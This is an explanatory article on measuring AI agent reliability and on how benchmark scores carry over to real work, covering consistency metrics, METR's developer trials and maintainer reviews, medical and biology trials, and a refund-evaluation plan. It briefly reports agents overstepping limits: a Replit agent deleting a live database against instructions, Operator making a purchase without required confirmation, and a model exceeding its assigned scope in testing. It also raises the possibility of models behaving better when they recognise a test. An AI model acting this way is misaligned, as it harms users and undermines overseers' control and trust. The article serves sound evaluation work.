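The preprint's score was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, which is useful, but the team had intended a smooth scale. The correction can only raise scores. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. That range is not comparable with later results because, besides the correction, the final version has newer models and a repaired GAIA harness without the leaks described earlier.

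The new formula has a smaller flaw, because five runs are too few to show how inconsistent an agent is. An agent that has a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but in five runs it will often get the same result four or five times by luck, and its average score will be 0.20. The erratic agent from the example should score 0.36 but would average about 0.49. More runs would shrink this error, and with 20 the erratic agent would average about 0.39.

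### What the 15 models did

Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives the following results.

| | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Safety (not in the total) | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Consistency was weak for most models, especially on GAIA. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives GPT-5.5 an outcome consistency of 0.60. A question with mixed results scores either 0.04 or 0.36, so an average of 0.60 means between 42% and 63% of the questions had mixed results. For the models with the highest score, 0.84, the share was between 17% and 25%. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action in each run but took them in a different order. Their costs also varied a lot, which makes budgeting hard.

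Some of the variation on GAIA may come from the web, since pages and search results can change between runs. The team also set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness, for all but the reasoning models, which don't support this and ran on their default settings. Most of the reasoning models were recent, so newer models may look less consistent than they would under equal settings.

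Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed. On GAIA, ten of the 15 models had a perfect score for tool failures. Rewording the instructions produced a much wider range of scores, from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording lowers accuracy less on τ-bench because an airline agent has few valid actions, while an agent that misreads a research question can start an entirely different search. These scores are accuracy ratios, so a weak model can still score well. The only model with perfect scores for all three kinds of change on GAIA got 34.4% of the questions right.

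Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A booking agent that reports 80% confidence on every job and gets 80% right is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use its confidence to decide which bookings to check.

That agent would also get a good Brier score. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, so an agent that gives its average accuracy, *a*, as its confidence on every task scores 1 − *a*(1 − *a*). With GPT-5.5's accuracy, such an agent would score 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.77 on GAIA. GPT-5.5 itself scored 0.84 and 0.80. So its confidence in individual tasks was no more informative than its average accuracy would have been on τ-bench, and only slightly more informative on GAIA.

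Claude Opus 4.7 did somewhat better at recognizing its own failures. On τ-bench, it and Claude Opus 4.5 were the only models whose accuracy rose even modestly when the researchers left out the tasks they were least confident about. On GAIA, it was the only model that was consistently underconfident, meaning that it succeeded more often than it predicted. An underconfident agent is safer than an overconfident one but leads staff to waste time on unnecessary checks. A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objected that a model's answer about its own confidence can depend on the wording of the question. Rabanser and colleagues defend the method, saying that people who use commercial models through standard interfaces rarely have another way to get a confidence estimate.

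### How bad the failures are

The team uses "safety" narrowly to mean how often an agent breaks rules during its task and how much harm results. On τ-bench, the rules include checking a customer's identity and charging the right amount. Newer models broke these rules much less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations).

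An agent that does the worst possible thing in one task out of 100 and behaves perfectly in the other 99 gets a safety score of 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging it with consistency would make a rare disaster even harder to see. But a rare disaster is already hard to see in the safety score itself, so the association would learn more from a list of the worst things the agent did.

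GPT-4o judged the violations, and the conversion from its ratings to the final score is lenient. It was told to rate the exposure of personal data as "high" severity, 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, but all ratings in that range count as medium in the final score, with half the weight of the worst violations. The PREreview reviewer pointed out that an AI judge of harm also needs to be reliable, and the researchers list this among the study's limitations.

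A coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have revealed this weakness before release. That is plausible, but they matched metrics to incidents afterwards and didn't test the agents involved. Safety tests can also find problems that never arise in customer-service tasks. For example, in September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, working in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, exceeded its assigned scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

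### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study's main finding is that accuracy rose rapidly over two years while reliability improved only slightly. According to Princeton, the newest models fit this pattern. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's latest models were clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but reliability rose only a little on τ-bench, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

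The overall reliability score may exaggerate how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because the two have different scales. Averaged over both benchmarks, the least accurate model got 16.7% of tasks right and the most accurate 80.0%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even an agent that failed every task and always reported zero confidence would get full marks for two parts of reliability, outcome consistency and predictability.

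Some parts of the score also have little room to rise. Tests of how models handle tool failures and changed data formats make up two-ninths of the total, and most models already score near 1 on both. Harsher tests might have revealed progress or problems in these areas. The total also excludes safety, where recent models improved markedly. Excluding it is sensible, but makes overall progress look slower.

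More accurate models were also usually more reliable. The rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability, calculated from the published tables, is about 0.88 across both benchmarks and 0.71 on GAIA alone. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a calibrated model's Brier score rises with accuracy once accuracy is above 50%. Still, the most accurate of the 15 models was also one of the three most reliable.

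The evidence of a lag is much stronger for consistency alone. GPT-5.5's consistency score, averaged over both benchmarks, was 0.72, the same as that of the model that got only 16.7% of tasks right. Weak discrimination on GAIA is another gap, and neither finding depends on how the team combined the metrics. "Consistency and self-knowledge lag behind accuracy" would be a better summary than "reliability lags".

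In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other ways they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments. Reliability has also improved more slowly than accuracy, but its progress isn't necessarily slow. Extending the preprint's results in a straight line would give perfect reliability in about three years. They don't believe the trend will stay linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

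They also consider whether consistency stops mattering once accuracy is high enough. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. The right threshold depends on the kind of mistake. At 99.9%, the association would still have about five mistakes a year, which would be acceptable if they were wasted visits but not if they were missed gas leaks.

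### Evidence that newer models repeat their successes

The study of token budgets by McFadyen and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers separated three possible reasons why newer models scored higher. A newer model might solve tasks that older ones couldn't, solve the same tasks with fewer tokens, or solve them in a larger share of its runs. They call the last reason reliability and measure it only on tasks that the model solved in at least two runs.

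Newer models were more reliable in this sense on five of the six benchmarks in this analysis. Those five covered software engineering, mathematics, expert questions and cybersecurity. The sixth, the medical benchmark HealthBench, showed no clear change. On the cybersecurity tasks and FrontierMath, the gains were mostly on harder tasks. The estimated effect was largest on FrontierMath, but the study used only 12 of its problems.

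Newer models achieved this result despite a disadvantage. They solve harder tasks, which then count towards their reliability, while older models take no penalty for tasks they never solve. So the improvement is unlikely to come from which tasks were counted.

However, a run in this study counted as successful if any of up to 999 submitted answers was right, so success did not mean that the model's first answer was right. Suppose a booking agent has a 40% chance of being right on each attempt. With five attempts, it would be right at least once about 92% of the time, and would look reliable by this rule even though most of its first bookings were wrong. Repeated submissions raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 17 points on average and on FrontierMath by 6.

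The researchers also tried counting only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct solution kept it. The reliability gain therefore applies most easily to ordinary use in software engineering.

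### How both studies could be right

The Princeton study counts a task that an agent always fails as perfectly consistent, while McFadyen and colleagues leave such tasks out. If an agent starts to sometimes solve a task it used to always fail, its consistency score will therefore fall in the Princeton study, but not necessarily in McFadyen and colleagues' study.

Suppose the association compares an older and a newer agent on 100 jobs, with five runs each.

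| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs right in all five runs | 0 | 40 |
| Jobs right in three runs of five | 20 | 40 |
| Jobs never right | 80 | 20 |
| Average accuracy | 12% | 64% |
| Outcome consistency (Princeton) | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Success rate on jobs it can solve (McFadyen) | 60% | 80% |

If the 40 jobs that the newer agent always gets right include the 20 that the older one sometimes got right, the newer agent is at least as likely to succeed on every job. Yet its outcome consistency is 0.19 lower, while its success rate on solvable jobs is 20 points higher.

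If this explains the conflict, outcome consistency should be high for very weak models, lower for middling ones and high again for strong ones. The GAIA results roughly follow that pattern. The two least accurate models, at 12.9% and 25.7%, had consistency scores of 0.84 and 0.82. The four most accurate, all above 68%, scored 0.83 or 0.84, and every model in between scored from 0.58 to 0.76. The pattern rests on 15 models and one benchmark, so it could be partly due to chance, and GPT-5.5 is less consistent than its 62.8% accuracy would suggest. But it fits the idea that many models have only partly learned these tasks and the strongest are becoming more consistent again.

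Consistency is also more useful in the strongest models than in the weakest, because the strongest mostly repeat successes. A model with 12.9% accuracy can reach an outcome consistency of 0.84 only by failing most of the questions every time. Reporting pass^5 next to outcome consistency would make this clear, because questions that a model always fails add nothing to pass^5.

Differences in test conditions could explain more of the disagreement. McFadyen and colleagues let models find and fix their own mistakes, and many of their tasks have a definite answer that a program can check. An airline agent that issues a wrong refund can't undo the mistake in the same way. The studies also covered different periods. McFadyen's main comparison began with models from May 2025, over a year after the oldest Princeton model, so it left out the early models whose constant failures count as consistency.

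Both teams ran each task several times, so someone could easily test this directly by calculating both measures from the same records, counting only the first answer in each run for one and any correct answer for the other. Until then, the best reading is probably that newer models repeat a success more often when they have time to try again, but many still give mixed results when the first attempt is final.

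### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons also show the gap between being able to do a task and doing it dependably. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about three hours at 80%. A manager who read that the model "can do 16-hour tasks" might not realize that it could fail half of them.

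METR gets both horizons, 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80%, from one curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. A task therefore has to be about five times shorter for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. Extending the curve gives a horizon of about 70 minutes for 90% success and less than four minutes for 99%. These last two figures are only illustrations, since the 16 hours is a lower bound and the shape of the curve so far from its middle is a guess. They still give some idea of how quickly the usable length of a task shrinks as failure becomes less acceptable.

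A horizon is an average over many tasks, so it doesn't show whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. Mythos Preview might fail the same fifth of three-hour tasks on every run, or it might fail each three-hour task on a fifth of its runs.

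## Comparing scores with results in real work

An agent that passes the same tests on every run can still leave people with more work than before. Someone has to write the request, check the result and fix whatever the tests didn't cover, and benchmark scores don't include that time. Researchers have to measure real work directly to find out whether a benchmark gain carries over to it.

### Three ways to look for transfer

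The housing association could run a randomised trial by tossing a coin for each incoming message. Staff would use the model on heads and work without it on tails. Managers would then compare how long messages took and how many emergencies staff missed in each group. Because the coin decides, the two groups of messages differ only by chance. Trials like this are the best evidence that AI caused a difference, but they are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small. By the time the results come out, the models are often a generation old.

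A cheaper method is expert review, in which people who know the job judge work that an automatic grader has already scored. This shows what the grader missed, but not whether the AI saved anyone time, because the reviewers see only a finished attempt.

Workplaces also keep records of what people produce. METR (2026) describes evidence from wide deployment as very plentiful, fairly cheap and drawn from a broad range of tasks. But it is prone to selection effects and often hard to interpret. For example, if the association's staff gave the model messages about squeaky hinges and handled the gas leaks themselves, their records would show that messages sorted with AI took less time, even if the model were useless. METR considers surveys a useful addition but a flawed one, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately.

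### The developers who thought they were faster

The best-known trial of this kind is METR's study of experienced programmers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they already contributed to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

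Each developer listed tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether to allow AI on each task. The tasks took about two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported their own working times, including time spent on changes after a colleague reviewed the code.

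The trial estimated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, or 19% longer, while the developers believed it had taken about 48. The 95% range for the increase is 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the 19% estimate adjusts for the tasks in the AI group, which happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' predictions.

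The developers were reasonably good at judging time in general, and their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged what AI contributed, even after months of using it.

Benchmarks of the period suggested the opposite. The best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help. Earlier trials with assigned programming exercises had also found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. In the trial that found the 56% speed-up, developers wrote a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass, which is much closer to a benchmark question than to maintaining a million lines of code.

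The result is limited to 16 developers working on large, mature projects that they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues say that AI tools might greatly speed up work on smaller or unfamiliar projects. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.

Developers also chose which tasks to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended tasks, where AI might have helped more. He found it plausible that AI had slowed him down in early 2025, but thought it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later.

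### A follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February METR (2026) published estimates from more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
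| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both ranges include zero. METR considers the numbers unreliable anyway, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save two hours in ten, or 20%. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers the other seven and shows a saving of half an hour in seven, or about 7%.

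Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the measured average time without AI would be too short, and the trial would again understate the time AI saved. Task times were also hard to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

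METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, gives an overall speed-up of 6%, and about 20% under assumptions chosen to favor a high estimate. It doesn't present either number as a best guess.

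Other study designs have drawbacks too. If METR gave everyone the same fixed tasks, developers couldn't hold any back, but the work would be less realistic. If it assigned each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, even more people would refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. Measuring a tool's effect gets harder once people depend on it. That dependence is weak evidence that they find the tool useful, but it doesn't show that they work faster, since developers in the first trial wrongly thought they did.

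### Code that passes the tests but stays out of the project

The trials measured people working with AI, so they couldn't show how good the AI's code was by itself. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on its own on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial. These tasks had taken the human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

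METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand to see whether they were ready to merge into the project's official code. None was ready, including the four that had passed every test.

| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
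| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Only four attempts passed the tests, so 25% is a single attempt. But passing seemed to be a weak indicator of whether the agent had also done the rest of the job.

The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix an attempt that passed and 42 minutes for an average one. Both are well under 1.3 hours, so a draft from the agent might still have been worth having. However, they made these estimates by comparing the agent's code with a finished human solution, and a developer without one would need longer to find what was wrong.

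In March METR (2026) reported a larger review by maintainers, who decide what goes into a project. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other or with their own past decisions. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

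Even on this more generous scale, the maintainers' scores were about 24 points below the benchmark's. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The 68% is based on 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's published ranges don't include. The model in the example would score 62% if the true rate were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. A sizeable gap would remain in either case.

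Flawed tests don't seem to explain the gap, although OpenAI's audit found many flawed tests among the benchmark's harder problems. METR showed the maintainers a sample of patches that had failed the tests, and the maintainers found valid work on only one of 27 problems.

The reasons for rejection also changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. From 3.7 to Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more patches. Most of the progress was in patches that now passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests with just three more patches than Opus 4 and improved mainly in code quality. Benchmark scores and maintainer acceptance therefore improved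 partly at different times, and a buyer who looked only at the score would have overrated the step from 3.7 to Opus 4.

METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark's, but calls this weak evidence. When it counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer normally revises a patch after review. METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. Still, a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean that a project could hand 60% of its problems to agents and merge their patches.

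### Records of what developers produce

The strongest evidence that the gains do carry over comes from records of output. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that pull requests (formal proposals to merge code) per developer had reached 2.09 times their baseline. The share that projects merged stayed flat, so the number merged per developer also about doubled. The share later reverted, or undone, stayed flat too, which suggests that reviewers weren't simply letting worse code through.

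This would be hard to explain if coding gains existed only on benchmarks. It doesn't contradict METR's reviews, though, because developers usually correct an agent's code before proposing it, and nobody corrected the code from METR's agents. The count may also overstate the gain. Becker and colleagues warn that AI can lead developers to split the same work into more pull requests, or to write longer code that does the same thing.

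In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. A release is a version that developers make available to users, so releases measure useful output better than lines of code or proposals do.

The difference doesn't have to mean that the extra code was bad. Suppose writing code takes up 36% of the work behind a release, and planning, testing and agreeing on what to build take up the rest. If AI made the coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, the whole job would take

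0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of the original time, and the same team could publish about 30% more releases. The 36% is only an illustration, and 180% is the top of a range, so the real figures needn't fit this explanation. But it shows why a large gain in one part of a job can become a modest gain in the whole. A 30% increase in releases would still be substantial.

### Chatbots, patients and medical advice

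Coding tests do not measure how well members of the public can get an answer out of a model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford team's randomised trial of this with 1,298 people in the UK. The data are from August to October 2024.

Each participant read a description of a patient with everyday symptoms. They chose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually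 the National Health Service's.

The team also gave the same cases and questions directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

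The table shows that the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full case, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

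Participants then failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Participants' final answers were only slightly better, with 39% of the conditions they listed being relevant. Someone without medical training has little basis for choosing between two plausible diagnoses for a headache.

The team also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

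Replacing the participants with another language model did not reproduce the human results. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, well above the human rate. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, they were either always right or always wrong about what to do, while people's answers varied. Simulated patients and people also named the right condition in different cases. Evaluators who use simulated users to make a benchmark more realistic should therefore check them against real users.

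Comparing the models with their users is slightly unfair on the users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances than a participant who listed one or two. This can't explain why people using the chatbots did no better than people using an ordinary web search, which is the more important comparison for a health service. The participants were also only imagining their symptoms, and all three models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better.

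### Novices in a laboratory

Some safety researchers worry that models might make dangerous skills easier to learn. Models have outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but those tests don't involve handling equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores translate into laboratory skill.

For eight weeks from June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available near the end. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to use.

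Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant, but the study can't rule out a large effect in either direction, because the uncertainty range for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

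Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance even in a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers then pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

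The models gave good step-by-step instructions but often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong, and beginners couldn't easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows techniques that are hard to put into words. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. 40% of the group never uploaded a picture to a model.

The benchmarks probably measured knowledge that beginners could only partly use, so the result of 5.2% against 6.6% doesn't show that they measured nothing useful. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case for newer models or more skilled users.

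### Can one benchmark predict another?

Testing models in real work takes months, so it would help if scores on ordinary benchmarks predicted scores on benchmarks that resemble paid work. Zhu (2026) examined this in *One Capability or Many?*, using July 2026 scores from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests every model with the same harness. Zhu classed four of the twelve benchmarks as economic: GDPval, which imitates professional work; Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks; and two customer-service tests from the τ-bench family.

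Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. For example, a model that does well on science questions usually also does well on office tasks. Zhu took 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. He left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the average of the other eleven. That average explained 77% of the variance in the omitted scores.

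This is evidence that gains on one kind of test carry over to another, because a company that had tuned its model narrowly to one benchmark would be unlikely to improve on all the others as well. A summary with three underlying factors instead of a single average explained 81%. That small advantage appeared only with the simpler prediction methods, which fitted best, and it also held for most of the non-economic benchmarks. Zhu found no separate "economic" ability by the rule he had fixed in advance.

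The 77% comes from models of very different strength, so it doesn't measure how accurate a prediction would be for a particular buyer. Much of the variation the scores share comes from progress over time. Release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variance in the economic scores. The prediction's typical error was nearly half a standard deviation. That is small compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one, but it may be larger than the gap between two current leaders, and buyers usually have to choose between models released around the same time.

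The eleven tests also included the other three economic ones. Zhu notes that hiding all four at once, which he didn't do, would have better tested whether academic scores predict economic ones. All twelve tests are benchmarks, so their agreement can't show that any of them predicts results at work. METR suspects that the gap it found between automatic tests and maintainers' judgments also applies to benchmarks such as GDPval.

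### Why the gaps arise

METR's reviews give the clearest evidence that one cause of the gap is quality standards that maintainers apply and the tests don't check. Maintainers reviewed the same patches that the tests scored, so the gap in these reviews can't come from a poor prompt or from the model trying harder in one setting. This gap could shrink if developers learn to train models on those standards. METR points out that much recent training rewards models for passing automatic checks, and that language models might be able to judge documentation and style well enough to provide a similar reward.

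Becker and colleagues also listed missing context among five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown. Developers said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, and they lost more time on tasks they already knew well. A benchmark question normally contains everything needed to answer it. The housing association's staff may know that a tenant plays down every problem, or that a boiler has already failed twice this winter, but the model is given only "heating a bit off again".

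Checking takes time even when the answer is right. In the first METR trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and in the recorded sessions they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. If a task takes time *T* by hand, asking the AI and checking its answer takes time *c*, and the answer is usable with probability *p*, then a person who starts again after a failure needs on average

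*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*.

That is less than *T* only if *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. For an hour's work that takes 20 minutes to request and check, the AI has to be right more than a third of the time. In the association's case, a manager can read a message and decide whether it is urgent in about twenty seconds, and checking the model's mark would take just as long. The model would save time only on messages that nobody checks, so the saving depends on how far the association can trust the model.

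Results also depend on the people using the model, even when they are experts. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. The developers in METR's trial had a different problem. They could judge the AI's work, but they were already fast without it. AI may help most when people know enough to spot its mistakes but would take a long time to do the work themselves, such as when an experienced programmer joins an unfamiliar project. These studies are consistent with that explanation, but none of them tested it.

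A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. It can do this from the format alone, even if it has never seen the questions. The GAIA tasks in the Princeton study had "gaia-benchmark" in their folder names, and multiple-choice questions with labelled options are rare in real work. If a model follows rules more carefully or works harder when a request looks like a test, its score will overstate its performance in ordinary use, and new questions in the same format won't reveal the problem.

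None of the trials here was designed to detect this. It can't explain the maintainers' rejections, because the maintainers judged the same code the benchmark had scored. It could explain part of the gap in the Oxford study, where the models were given a complete case and an exam-style question when tested alone, but ordinary chat messages when tested with participants. The symptoms missing from those chats are a simpler explanation and probably account for more of the gap. To separate the two, a researcher could give a model the same facts once as an exam question and once as a worried message from a patient, and compare how often it recommends going to hospital.

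## Planning an evaluation for a decision

Few organisations can run a trial with a thousand participants before they adopt a new model, but most can combine the cheaper methods into one plan. Suppose an online shop gets 1,000 refund requests a week. Staff decide all of them, and the managers want to know whether a new model could issue refunds without anyone checking them. The shop and its costs are invented, but the same calculations work with real figures.

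### The claim and the cost of a mistake

The managers could test whether this version of the model, with the shop's tools and refund policy, makes the wrong decision on less than 2% of the requests that customers actually send. A claim like "the model is good at customer service" is too vague to test.

The 2% comes from the shop's costs. Staff spend three minutes on each request, which costs $1.50, and an average mistake costs $60. Letting the model decide alone is cheaper if its failure rate is below 2.5% ($1.50 / $60). A limit of 2% leaves some margin. If staff get 1% of requests wrong, the break-even rate rises to 3.5%, so the managers should also check some past decisions to estimate the staff's error rate.

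Next, the shop has to define a wrong decision. It can start from the four violations that Rabanser and colleagues looked for in τ-bench: making unauthorized changes, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping the identity check, and letting a customer talk the agent out of following the policy. The shop should add wrongly refusing a refund to this list.

A test that doesn't count refusals can rank a useless model above a useful one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that did nothing passed all of these and scored 38%, while an agent using GPT-4o scored 35%. If the shop counted only wrong payments, a model that refused every customer would get full marks.

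Some mistakes are too serious to include in an average, such as sending a refund to a stranger's account. Even a test of 299 requests with no such mistake would show only that the rate is under 1%, which could still mean ten a week. The payment software should make these mistakes impossible by returning money only to the original card, never refunding more than the purchase price, and passing anything over $200 to a person. Instructions to the model are weaker protection. Rabanser and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. The agent bought some for $31.43 without getting the confirmation that OpenAI's safeguard required.

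### Choosing the requests

The shop should draw its test requests at random from the past three months. If 30 customers complained about the same batch of broken kettles, it should keep only one of those requests, because the model will probably treat them alike. Another set of 60 requests can cover expensive items and suspected fraud. The shop should report those results separately, since such requests are much rarer in normal business.

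*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The shop needs generalized accuracy, because it will never receive exactly the same requests again.

Two experienced employees then decide each request separately, using the policy and the customer's record as it stood when the request arrived. Past decisions alone aren't a reliable answer key, because some of them were probably wrong.

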